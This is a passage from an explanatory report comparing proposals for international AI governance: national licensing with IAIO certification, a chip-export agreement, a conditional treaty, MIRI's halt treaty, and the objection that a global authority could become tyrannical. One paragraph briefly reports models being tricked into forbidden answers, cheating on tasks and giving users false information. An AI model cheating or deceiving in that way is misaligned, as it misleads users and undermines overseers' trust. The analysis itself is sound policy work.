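2. A licence for each company that trains such models. The company has to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
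3. A licence for each data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The operator has to account for its chips, protect models against theft and turn away unlicensed developers.

The model threshold is a tenth of the EU's, so the 70-billion-parameter model that stays below the AI Act's threshold would need a licence here. The chip limit doesn't quite fit with it. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, and at that speed 900 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 days:

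900 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 86,400 seconds × 32 days ≈ 10²⁴

A data centre of that size would need no licence, so its operator would have no duty to notice that a customer was training a regulated model. A lower limit would close the gap. Trager and colleagues also suggest that total computing speed may be a better measure than the number of chips.

When a country applied for certification, the IAIO would check whether its laws contained the standard and whether its regulator could enforce them. It would probably look at results too. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body against money laundering, grades countries on 11 outcomes as well as on their laws. The IAIO could also keep a register of who owns AI chips, so that its auditors would not depend entirely on a country's own figures. A country with too few specialists could ask the IAIO to inspect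 its companies directly, but the government would remain responsible for any penalties.

The certificate would get its value from trade, because certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified ones. A strict version of this rule would cover any product developed using AI from an uncertified country, which could include a tractor. Certified countries could also refuse to export chips and advanced models to uncertified countries. They could still deny these exports to a certified country for other reasons, such as military rivalry.

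Some governments would want to keep trading while others applied the restrictions. To prevent this, the IAIO could make applying the restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept buying from uncertified suppliers would lose its own certificate. This punishment would be automatic unless governments agreed to stop it, whereas normally they have to agree before they can punish a violation.

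### How a country could gain and lose its certificate

Meridia is an invented country with one AI developer and several large data centres. The sums and deadlines in this example are also invented, but the powers are those Trager and colleagues describe.

Meridian companies earn $5 billion a year from AI products sold abroad, 80 per cent of it in certified countries. Staying out would put $4 billion of annual sales at risk, while meeting the standard would cost $2 billion a year, so the government applies for certification. Parliament introduces the three licences, sets up a regulator with 40 staff and bans AI imports from uncertified countries. The IAIO's auditors read the laws, interview the staff and review a sample of licence applications, and Meridia gets its certificate.

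Three years later the auditors return. According to the international register, one operator has bought 6,000 chips but has reported only 2,400 to the Meridian regulator. At the speed assumed above, the other 3,600 could train a model at the licence threshold in about eight days. The regulator had noticed the discrepancy and done nothing, because the operator is one of the country's largest employers. Meridia fails the audit because nobody enforces its laws, though they still match the standard word for word.

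The IAIO gives Meridia a year to put this right and puts it on a public watch list, much like the FATF's "grey list". It also sends experts to help the regulator. Trade continues, although some foreign customers start looking for other suppliers. The government replaces the head of the regulator but never makes the operator account for the missing chips. At the end of the year the IAIO withdraws the certificate.

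If the trade restrictions were voluntary, each government would now decide for itself whether to impose them, and Meridia's closest allies might keep trading. If they were a condition of certification, they would take effect everywhere without another decision. Meridian companies would lose their $4 billion of sales, and the data centres could not replace their chips as they aged, but the 3,600 missing chips would keep working. A tractor maker that used a Meridian model in its design work might also lose its foreign customers, although it had nothing to do with the missing chips.

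Meridia could complain to the World Trade Organization. Trager and colleagues think the restrictions would probably be lawful, because trade agreements allow measures necessary to protect life and health or a country's essential security. The judges would weigh how important the aim is, how much the restriction contributes to it, how far it limits trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. A ban on selling chips to Meridia would probably do well on these points. The ban on tractors would be much harder to defend, since it limits a lot of trade and does little for safety.

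The same figures show how the regime could collapse. If a large economy that buys half of Meridia's AI exports leaves the IAIO before the second audit, certified countries will account for only 30 per cent of these exports, and losing access to their markets would cost Meridia $1.5 billion a year. Complying still costs $2 billion, so Meridia would also gain by leaving, which would make the certificate less valuable to everyone else. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could start such a cascade. A new regime would struggle to attract members for the same reason, because Meridia has no economic reason to join until certified countries buy at least 40 per cent of its AI exports.

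### Making chip imports depend on certification

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes combining national rules, an international agency and an agreement among the countries that supply chips. The proposal is modelled on nuclear energy, where the IAEA monitors civilian facilities and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts the export of nuclear material to countries that don't comply. It relies mainly on chip controls because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips far more easily than they can find out which software was used to design a product such as a tractor.

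The national rules would apply to training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the example figure for the IAIO. When Belfield wrote, a US presidential order required developers to report runs of that size, though President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Belfield expected such reporting rules to develop into a permit system. A developer would at first only notify the government of a planned run, then have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before starting. It would also have to pass independent tests before release and let auditors see how it used its data centres. Security requirements would become stricter as models became more capable. In 2024 no company met the third of the five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, the level meant to stop organised criminals and disloyal employees. Governments could prevent a company that refused oversight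 from acquiring the chips for a frontier model.

An International AI Agency (IAIA) would harmonise national rules and monitor compliance. Like the IAEA, it would also promote access to the technology. Belfield expects it to grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. At first it might only compare companies' promises with what they had published. Visits to data centres would come much later, and he would limit them to randomly chosen chips so that inspectors learned no trade secrets. The agency would examine individual companies and facilities, whereas the IAIO would normally examine only countries, but he considers this a difference of degree.

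To press countries to comply, members of the Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. An excluded country could buy them again once it complied. The agreement would need few members, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would cover only about one chip in 400,000, so it would hardly affect phones or cars. Stockpiling would not help an excluded country for long, since each new generation of chips soon makes the last one uncompetitive.

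Belfield lists the drawbacks himself. The agreement would encourage smuggling, training methods that need less computation, and new chip industries in the excluded countries. Like the NPT, it would divide the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not. It could also increase tension with China.

The threat would most influence countries that can buy advanced chips and want more of them, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. As Belfield describes it, US export controls had already cut China off from these chips in 2024, so the agreement could not take anything more away. It could instead offer to resume sales in return for verified compliance, which he considers an advantage of the agreement. But he expects the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. In that case China could not be certified, so it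 would gain nothing by meeting the standard.

### A treaty with safety institutes as judges

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals from the previous two years and outlines its own. Under this "conditional" treaty, companies could develop models above a compute threshold only under close supervision, and development would stop if the supervisors found the risk unacceptable. To be effective, the treaty would have to include the United States and China.

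The outline gives no figure for the threshold. The safety institutes would set and revise it, and decide how to calculate it, and they could add other criteria. They would also examine each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management, because those checks involve fewer secrets. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much each one uses. The treaty has no exemption for an international research laboratory, although several earlier proposals would let one build models that nobody else may build.

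The paper is less clear about who could stop a company. Its abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but in the detailed provisions the institutes only judge the risk, and governments must ensure that development stops. The difference would matter if, for example, the American institute found an American model too dangerous and the President wanted development to continue.

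Institutes would also have to rely on each other's findings. The most thorough tests require access that a government may grant only to its own institute, so American officials would examine American models and Chinese officials would examine Chinese ones. A treaty meant to create a common rule would therefore still depend on mutual recognition. This can work between friendly countries, as in 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Rival governments, however, would suspect each other's institutes of going easy on their own companies. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce this suspicion.

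### Where authority would collect

All three proposals leave national governments in charge of their companies, but they divide the powers of writing, checking and enforcing differently:

| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who enforces | What a non-member loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | The IAIO with national regulators and companies; each country then passes its own laws | National regulators check companies; the IAIO checks countries | National governments against companies; trading partners against countries | Sales of AI products in certified countries and, if members agree, supplies of chips and models |
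| International AI Agency with Secure Chips Agreement | National governments, with common standards developed through the agency | National regulators and the agency | National governments against companies; chip-exporting states against countries | Large purchases of the most advanced chips |
| Conditional treaty | The governments that join; safety institutes set the threshold | Safety institutes, private auditors and possibly international inspectors | National governments | No fixed loss; trade and shared benefits are possible incentives |

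Certification concentrates authority in the people who write the standard and conduct the audits. The IAIO can't fine a company or seize a chip, but if a negative audit automatically triggers trade restrictions, an auditor's opinion of a national regulator can shut the whole country out of its export markets. Stronger automatic enforcement makes that opinion, and the country's ability to appeal it, more important.

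Belfield's design leaves the final decision on chip exports to the exporting states. They could ignore the agency's findings, or demand unrelated favours from a compliant country before letting it have chips. He also discusses technical features that would increase this power. A chip could be built to slow down or stop unless it regularly received a signed permission from outside, and whoever issued the permissions could shut down data centres in other countries.

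The safety institutes would have the most combined authority under the conditional treaty. They would decide which models fall under the rules, examine them and judge whether development must stop. But there would be many institutes, each answering to its own government, and none could close a company by itself. The American and Chinese institutes would probably have the most influence, because they would have the closest access to the leading models.

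### What an auditor could certify

No agreed test shows that a frontier model is safe. Britain's AI safety institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a model as safe, as Scholefield and colleagues report. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who explains that a model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but a model that answers them well may still be of little use to a beginner. Righetti proposes more demanding tests, such as a trial that compares what non-experts achieve with and without the model. Nuclear regulators in the United States have a numerical target, less than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that a reactor's core is damaged, but nobody can yet calculate such a figure for a frontier model.

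This is a bigger problem for the conditional treaty than for certification. The treaty requires a judgement about the model itself, whereas the IAIO could already check whether a regulator issues licences, knows where the chips are and punishes violations. Its certificate would show that a country supervises its developers, but the public might easily take it to mean that the developers' models are safe.

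Researchers don't agree on the compute threshold either. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference. The lowest would cover a model with one billion parameters trained on about 170 billion tokens, which is tiny compared with frontier models. Researchers also disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Belfield wants it to rise, so that it applies only to the few companies at the frontier. Most others want to lower it as training methods improve. A rising threshold would miss a dangerous ability once models could be trained to have it with little compute, whereas a falling one would cover those models but would eventually apply to many more developers, in more countries.

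Some researchers want to revise the threshold every couple of months, which is too fast for most parliaments. Countries would have to agree in advance to accept each new threshold, which would hand part of their lawmaking to the standard-setters. Choosing the threshold also requires knowledge of the latest training methods, which developers and their governments want to keep secret. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a limit without revealing its technical reasons. The other members would then have to accept the limit on trust, and might suspect it was chosen to hold back their own companies.

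### Military systems and models already released

The IAIO would not regulate AI that a state builds under its own authority for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues defend this by pointing out that companies build most frontier AI, and that military agreements would take longer. A civilian regime could also serve as a trial for later military rules. But in the meantime, an intelligence agency could train a model far above the threshold without risking its country's certificate. A government that disliked the civilian rules could move a company's project under its defence ministry. The exemption therefore leaves a large part of the competition between states outside the regime.

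The conditional treaty would "ideally" include military models, but inspectors would then need access to some of the world's most secret facilities. Limits on chips have an advantage here because armed forces need the same chips as companies. A country that couldn't import them would find it harder to build a frontier model for any purpose.

None of these measures can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Anyone with the file can copy it exactly, run it with much less computation than training it took, and remove its safeguards by training it a little further. Trade limits don't fit this case well. If a company in certified Norway released a model and a company in uncertified Meridia removed its safeguards, a rule based only on where the original training took place would still let the Meridian product through.

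Common standards could reduce future dangerous releases, since a regulator can require tests before a developer publishes a model. Trager and colleagues therefore want supervision to begin before training. As with regulatory arbitrage, a single capable country outside the regime could undermine these controls.

### How long chip access would remain a threat

A threat to withhold chips works only while few countries can make them. Each refusal gives an excluded country more reason to build its own industry, and a new producer outside the agreement would have ready customers. Belfield believed in 2024 that independent production was years if not decades away, because the existing supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. He also assumes that better AI will continue to require much more computation, and estimated that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much as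 GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. He concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if progress came to depend less on computation, or if developers learned to spread training over many small data centres.

A developer in an excluded country could also rent computing power abroad over the internet, so the restrictions would have to cover cloud companies as well as chip makers. The data-centre licence and reporting duties in the conditional treaty would help, provided that operators checked who was behind each customer.

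Even if the regime completely controlled chip sales, it could put little pressure on the countries that run it. If the United States failed an audit, the other members would have to deny advanced chips to the country whose companies design most of them. The Netherlands could stop selling its chip-making machines to American factories, but a small ally is unlikely to do so over a failed audit.

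## Proposals for a treaty that can halt development

A regulator that issues licences has to know which applications to refuse. Some researchers believe no regulator could know this for artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, because nobody has worked out how to make such a system safe. They want countries to stop its development instead of setting standards for it. One of the most detailed plans comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen draft articles and a commentary on each.

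### Why a safety standard may be too weak

An AI model's behaviour comes from automated training rather than code that engineers write line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can tell from those numbers which goals it will pursue or how it will act in a new situation. Developers still can't stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, and some models cheat on tasks or give users false information despite their developers' efforts. Scher and colleagues conclude that developers are not on course to control systems far more capable than people, and that an international standards body would have no better idea how to do so.

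Standards for other technologies often improve after accidents. When an aircraft crashes, investigators look for the cause and regulators change the rules. That method fails if the first serious accident with a superintelligence leaves nobody able to change anything.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. But nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, whereas the 10 per cent figure comes from expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming that AI had come to outperform people at every task. The paper also doesn't fully defend its claim that developers will fail to solve the problem in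 time. Someone who expects them to learn enough from weaker systems has much less reason to accept a ban.

Some AI companies hope AI will do the safety research, which might make a short pause enough. Scher and colleagues think this approach could work if developers became far more careful, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. The first systems able to help may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also have to trust the work of systems that might themselves be unsafe.

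A halt postpones the problem of certification but does not solve it. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the ban once safety researchers had a multi-year record of success and agreed on which methods work. They also mention strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. Somebody would still have to judge whether the methods would work on a system that nobody had yet built. The halt would allow perhaps decades to find out, without pressure from a close competitor.

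### An agreement run by two governments

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but no one else did, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want every country to stop, led by the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place.

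The American and Chinese governments would form the first Executive Council. Both would have to agree on every new decision, and either could veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff. Other countries could join the agreement and might later get seats on the council. Until then they could propose amendments, but the council could ignore them. An amendment that both council members supported would take effect for everyone. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that a small council can change the rules quickly and that no agreement will work without both powers.

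*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same technical limits but spreads authority more widely. Article III creates an International Superintelligence Agency with three parts. All member countries sit in a Conference of the Parties, which meets at least once a year, sets policy, adopts the budget and elects ten members of a 15-seat Executive Council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other five seats. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General does the daily work, such as tracking chips, and proposes changes to the thresholds.

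| Decision | Related draft treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Change a threshold in an emergency | Director-General, for up to 30 days | Director-General, for up to 30 days |
| Make the change last | Majority of council members voting | United States and China together |
| Order a surprise inspection | Majority of the council | United States and China together |
| Say of other countries | One vote each in the Conference | Recommendations only |

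No country has a veto on the larger council. It can meet with ten members present, so six votes could be enough to lower a threshold even if the United States and China both objected. This would protect smaller countries from a deal between the two powers, but neither power is likely to let others outvote it on a technology in which it leads.

### What the ban covers

The agreement sorts training runs by the amount of computation they use:

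- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without reporting it.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval in advance and has to accept monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.

The agreement would also ban further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that existed before it. People could keep using these models, many of which anyone can download. The Technical Body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving cars, unless a council member objected.

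Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the level Trager and colleagues used as an example of where a developer should need a licence. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the frontier because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and to leave a margin for better training methods.

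The middle band covers much smaller training runs than the proposals for licensing do. Suppose a university in Brazil wants to train a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Brazil would have to report the run and submit the training code, and the university would have to let the Technical Body's staff examine the data under supervision. An American and a Chinese inspector would then travel to the site to check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and either could refuse to give the written permission the university needed.

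### Registering the chips

Enforcing a limit on training requires knowing where the chips are. Member countries would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find all clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, and place them in registered buildings open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but they couldn't move or destroy them without supervision.

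Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced processors, so they are easier to track. Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty led by China, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear material, under which it accepts inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips.

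The hard part is finding chips that somebody has already hidden. The times in this table assume that the chips run at half their top speed and use low-precision arithmetic, which is faster:

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | Very good |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably good |
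| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Poor below this size |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Poor |

The weak spot is clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips, which intelligence services might overlook but which could pass the legal limit in weeks or months. One such run would produce only a model somewhat below DeepSeek-V3, which would not be catastrophic. But Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days, although a site that large would be hard to conceal.

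### What outsiders can verify

An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect such a site's heat and power lines. Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists what outsiders could confirm now or soon: how much computing power a developer has, where it is, how much of it goes to training, where the training data came from, and whether the developer carried out the safety tests it promised. Outsiders can't yet reliably verify a model's inner workings, which is one reason to base a treaty on computing power.

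*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware measures by how close they are to use. Governments could already use several of them, including physical inspections, export controls, billing records from cloud companies and rough measurements of electricity use. But electricity use alone doesn't show whether computers are training AI or running a climate simulation. Software that also analysed network traffic and chip activity recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

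Engineers could soon check a chip's location as well. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the location, and a worldwide network of a few dozen might cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

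The measures most useful between rival states are the least ready. One is a chip that counts its own operations and can't be altered without leaving traces. Another is proof of training, in which the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used, and an inspector repeats some of the steps to check that they lead from one copy to the next. Both still need research. Ansari cites estimates that counting chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be used in enough data centres, or roughly five and a half to eight years in all.

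Meters added to existing chips would be quicker to install, but they record only electricity use and traffic between chips, not which calculation the chips performed. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, some experts think that reliable verification hardware could be in large-scale production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think that hardware good enough for rival states is impossible.

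Scher and colleagues propose measures that would make the agreement possible with today's technology. They would station inspectors and cameras in data centres, and connect chips with cables that are fast enough to run a finished model but too slow to train one. If inspectors still couldn't verify how the chips were being used, the operator would have to switch them off. This would require foreign officials to work permanently in private buildings. The slow cables may not help for long. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

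Inspectors would need the consent of both the United States and China to search an unregistered site, even if the site was in one of those countries. Each could therefore block a surprise inspection at home, and the other would have to rely on its spies and whistleblowers.

### Limits on research

A fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. According to the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for the same model falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued for four years, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop by a factor of 81, to about 1.2 × 10²², to keep the same models illegal. The limit on unregistered clusters would have to drop from 16 H100s to a fifth of one. That is about the power of a home computer, since MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer machines. Inspectors would eventually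 have to monitor private homes, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong in any case.

The proposed alternative is to restrict research on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of training across scattered computers, and on better AI chips. A division of the Technical Body would decide which of this work may continue under supervision and which is forbidden. Countries would have to stop people from conducting, funding, publishing or teaching forbidden research. Work on narrow applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

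American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked in the restricted fields, and the Technical Body could track where they were employed. The number of people involved is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development. But they admit that a few people using ordinary computers to pursue an entirely different approach to AI might escape notice.

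This is the broadest power in the agreement. The rules on clusters affect only people who own chips, but the rule about publishing and teaching applies to any lecturer in the field, and officials can move the boundary as the science changes. Scher and colleagues compare it to a 1946 American law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anybody thinks of it. They acknowledge that American courts have never settled whether that law is compatible with freedom of speech. In 1979 the government dropped its case against the magazine *The Progressive*, the case most likely to decide the question.

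Without the research ban, however, the thresholds would have to keep falling, and within a few years the treaty would have to control what millions of people do with their computers, rather than what a few thousand specialists do. A long halt would be hard to maintain without one of these controls.

### Force against facilities outside the agreement

Article XII allows a member country to take "Protective Actions" against anyone, including countries that never joined the treaty, if it has credible evidence that they are trying to build superintelligence. These actions can include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. Except in emergencies, the member must first try milder measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons, keep its action proportionate and stop when the danger has passed. The other members promise not to retaliate.

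In the two-state game, a government that expected enough harm from an AI disaster would hold back even without a treaty. The threat of force is meant for governments that expect less harm. Scher and colleagues say that deterrence has to work on leaders who wrongly believe that a hastily built superintelligence would benefit them.

The amount of force the article permits depends on a sentence in the definitions, under which anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Suppose that Meridia, the invented country, stays outside the agreement and uses 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model. Its engineers may want only a better translation service, but the assumption would still apply to them. If the Director-General lowered the threshold to 10²³ FLOP in an emergency, it would also apply to much smaller runs that were previously permitted.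 The requirement of proportionality should rule out an air strike on a translation service, but the attacking country makes that judgement first and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards. Since the council's decisions generally need the agreement of both members, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. A treaty also can't normally take rights away from a country that hasn't signed it, so Meridia would keep its right to defend itself against an air strike.

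They cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. They add that these show such measures are feasible, without showing that they work. All these attacks targeted countries without nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that the agreement is supposed to prevent.

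Article XII could still be applied to a country that left the agreement. Before leaving, the country would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, surrender or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

### Starting in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once. In their July conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote that the political will did not exist. The full paper describes a possible path, which they present as a scenario and not as a recommendation:

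1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home.
2. They set up secure lines of communication, tell each other about major training runs in advance and exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year.
3. They negotiate limits on training and research, and test ways to verify them.
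4. They bring the full agreement into force with other countries.

Safety research and preparations for a controlled end to the halt would follow. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing resembles a small part of the second stage, but it doesn't commit either country to announcing its training runs.

Each early step would be useful even if the later ones never came, but a slow start is still risky. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable of contributing much to the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training and let people run those models. By June 2026 Anthropic was describing how much of its research it delegated to AI. If models already in use can speed up AI research substantially, inspectors would also have to monitor what people ask them to do. Scher and colleagues expect this to be more intrusive,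 and it may prove impossible. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advises against smaller first steps that leave research running, because the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

### The costs its drafters accept

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would deprive people of useful AI, end the American lead and impose losses on companies and financial markets. Inspections could also expose commercial and military secrets. They consider this better than a race to superintelligence. Someone who puts the race's risk of extinction at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10 could reasonably disagree, particularly if the lost benefits included new medicines.

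They also concede that a government could abuse the agreement to strengthen authoritarian rule. The agreement would put large AI clusters under official supervision and give the authorities a reason to keep files on researchers. They answer that the present course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

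That comparison depends on a superintelligence that does what its owners want, but the case for the ban is that nobody knows how to build one. If Scher and colleagues are right about that, the present course is more likely to leave nobody in control than to leave ten people in control. Their answer is stronger for readers who are more optimistic about safety, because a dictator would need a superintelligence that reliably obeys orders. The agreement would do less to limit the AI that governments can already use for surveillance and propaganda, because existing models could stay in service.

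The suggested safeguards against abuse are narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries. The draft treaty gives whistleblowers a right to asylum and cancels any contract that would keep them silent. Disputes between countries go to the Executive Council, but there is no international court in which a researcher could challenge a ban on her work.

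## The objection that a global authority could become oppressive and permanent

Some critics think the greatest danger of global AI regulation is that an authority strong enough to stop an AI project anywhere in the world might turn oppressive, and that no outsider could then bring it down. A researcher whose work the MIRI agreement forbids could move to a country that hasn't joined, but she would have nowhere to go if every country had. A tyranny that never ends is itself an existential catastrophe, so a critic can accept everything supporters say about extinction and still reject a global authority.

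### The argument in five steps

The economist Bryan Caplan made the general case long before governments discussed regulating AI. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) examines whether a totalitarian government, one that demands complete obedience in every part of life, could rule the whole world and last. Caplan gave a 5 per cent probability that such a government would emerge within the next thousand years and survive for a thousand or more. In a passage he also posted on the blog Econlib (2008), he feared, though never enough to lose a night's sleep, that exaggerated warnings of doom would be used to justify world government, and that unification might be a greater threat than the dangers it was supposed to avert.

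The worry came up again in a 2023 debate about halting AI development. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, considered a worldwide halt unlikely, but thought the institutions enforcing one would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. She referred readers to Matthew Barnett, another participant, who argued that a halt lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

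Put together, the critics' argument runs like this:

1. Effective control of AI requires wide monitoring and the power to coerce people who don't comply.
2. Such powers outlive the purpose for which governments created them.
3. A worldwide regime leaves no country outside it as a refuge or a rival.
4. AI makes surveillance and enforcement cheap, so a regime needs few willing helpers.
5. A mistake in setting up the regime could therefore be permanent.

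The conclusion depends on all four premises, so its probability is sensitive to how likely each one is. If each premise has a 40 per cent chance of being true of a particular treaty, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is under 3 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is 41 per cent.

### Does enforcement require watching everyone?

The best-known picture of total monitoring comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks humanity may need the capacity for it. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white or grey, but a black one is a technology that would almost certainly devastate civilisation under present political conditions. Under those conditions, states can't reliably prevent every serious crime, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate.

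The remedy depends on the danger. If anybody could destroy a city with materials from a hardware shop, and one person in a million wanted to, the police would have to stop all of about 8,000 people in advance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a neck tag with cameras and microphones, software that flags suspicious behaviour, and officers who review what it flags. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. But if the danger came from two powerful states that were each tempted to strike first, watching private citizens would do little good, and somebody would have to restrain the states.

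Bostrom accepts much of the critics' case. He writes that a world government captured by a bad ideology might end political progress, because nobody could try an alternative and show that it worked better. He does not say whether the protection is worth that danger. A reader's reply to *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of Bostrom, notes that he discusses these downsides and ties the strength of his case to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He does want the capacity for global governance to exist before an emergency, since a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction and leave governments only days to respond.

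Frontier AI in 2026 doesn't resemble the hardware-shop case, because training a leading model takes a large data centre. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the participants in the 2023 debate largely agreed that a pause would ban only frontier models and leave smaller ones legal, perhaps with some regulation. The monitoring that the main proposals need varies a good deal:

| Proposal | What officials have to watch | Whom they watch |
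|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Large training runs and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips | Developers and data-centre operators |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Exports of the most advanced chips and, later, random chips in data centres | Chip sellers and their largest customers |
| Conditional treaty | Models above a threshold, and who rents computing power | Developers and cloud customers |
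| MIRI agreement | Clusters above 16 H100s, new AI chips, and research on training methods | Owners of clusters, chip makers and AI researchers |
| A long ban without limits on research | Eventually, home computers | Potentially everyone |

Counting large clusters doesn't require watching ordinary citizens. Only the last row comes close to Bostrom's tag, and Scher and colleagues themselves reject it. But Barnett's argument is about how enforcement changes over time. At the rate Ho and colleagues cite, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost $10,000 in ten years, and a ban on training it would then need either searches of private homes or limits on research like those in the MIRI agreement. The first premise is therefore false for an agreement about today's frontier, but it becomes more plausible each year that a ban on a fixed level of ability stays in place.

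Monitoring chips also creates a privacy problem that monitoring uranium doesn't. An inspector who tracks uranium to a power station learns nothing about the people who use the electricity. AI chips have thousands of legitimate uses, and an inspector who has to find out how a chip is being used may learn a lot about its user's business. Even the conditional treaty's rule that cloud companies identify their customers would give officials a list of who is renting computing power and how much.

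### Powers that outlast their purpose

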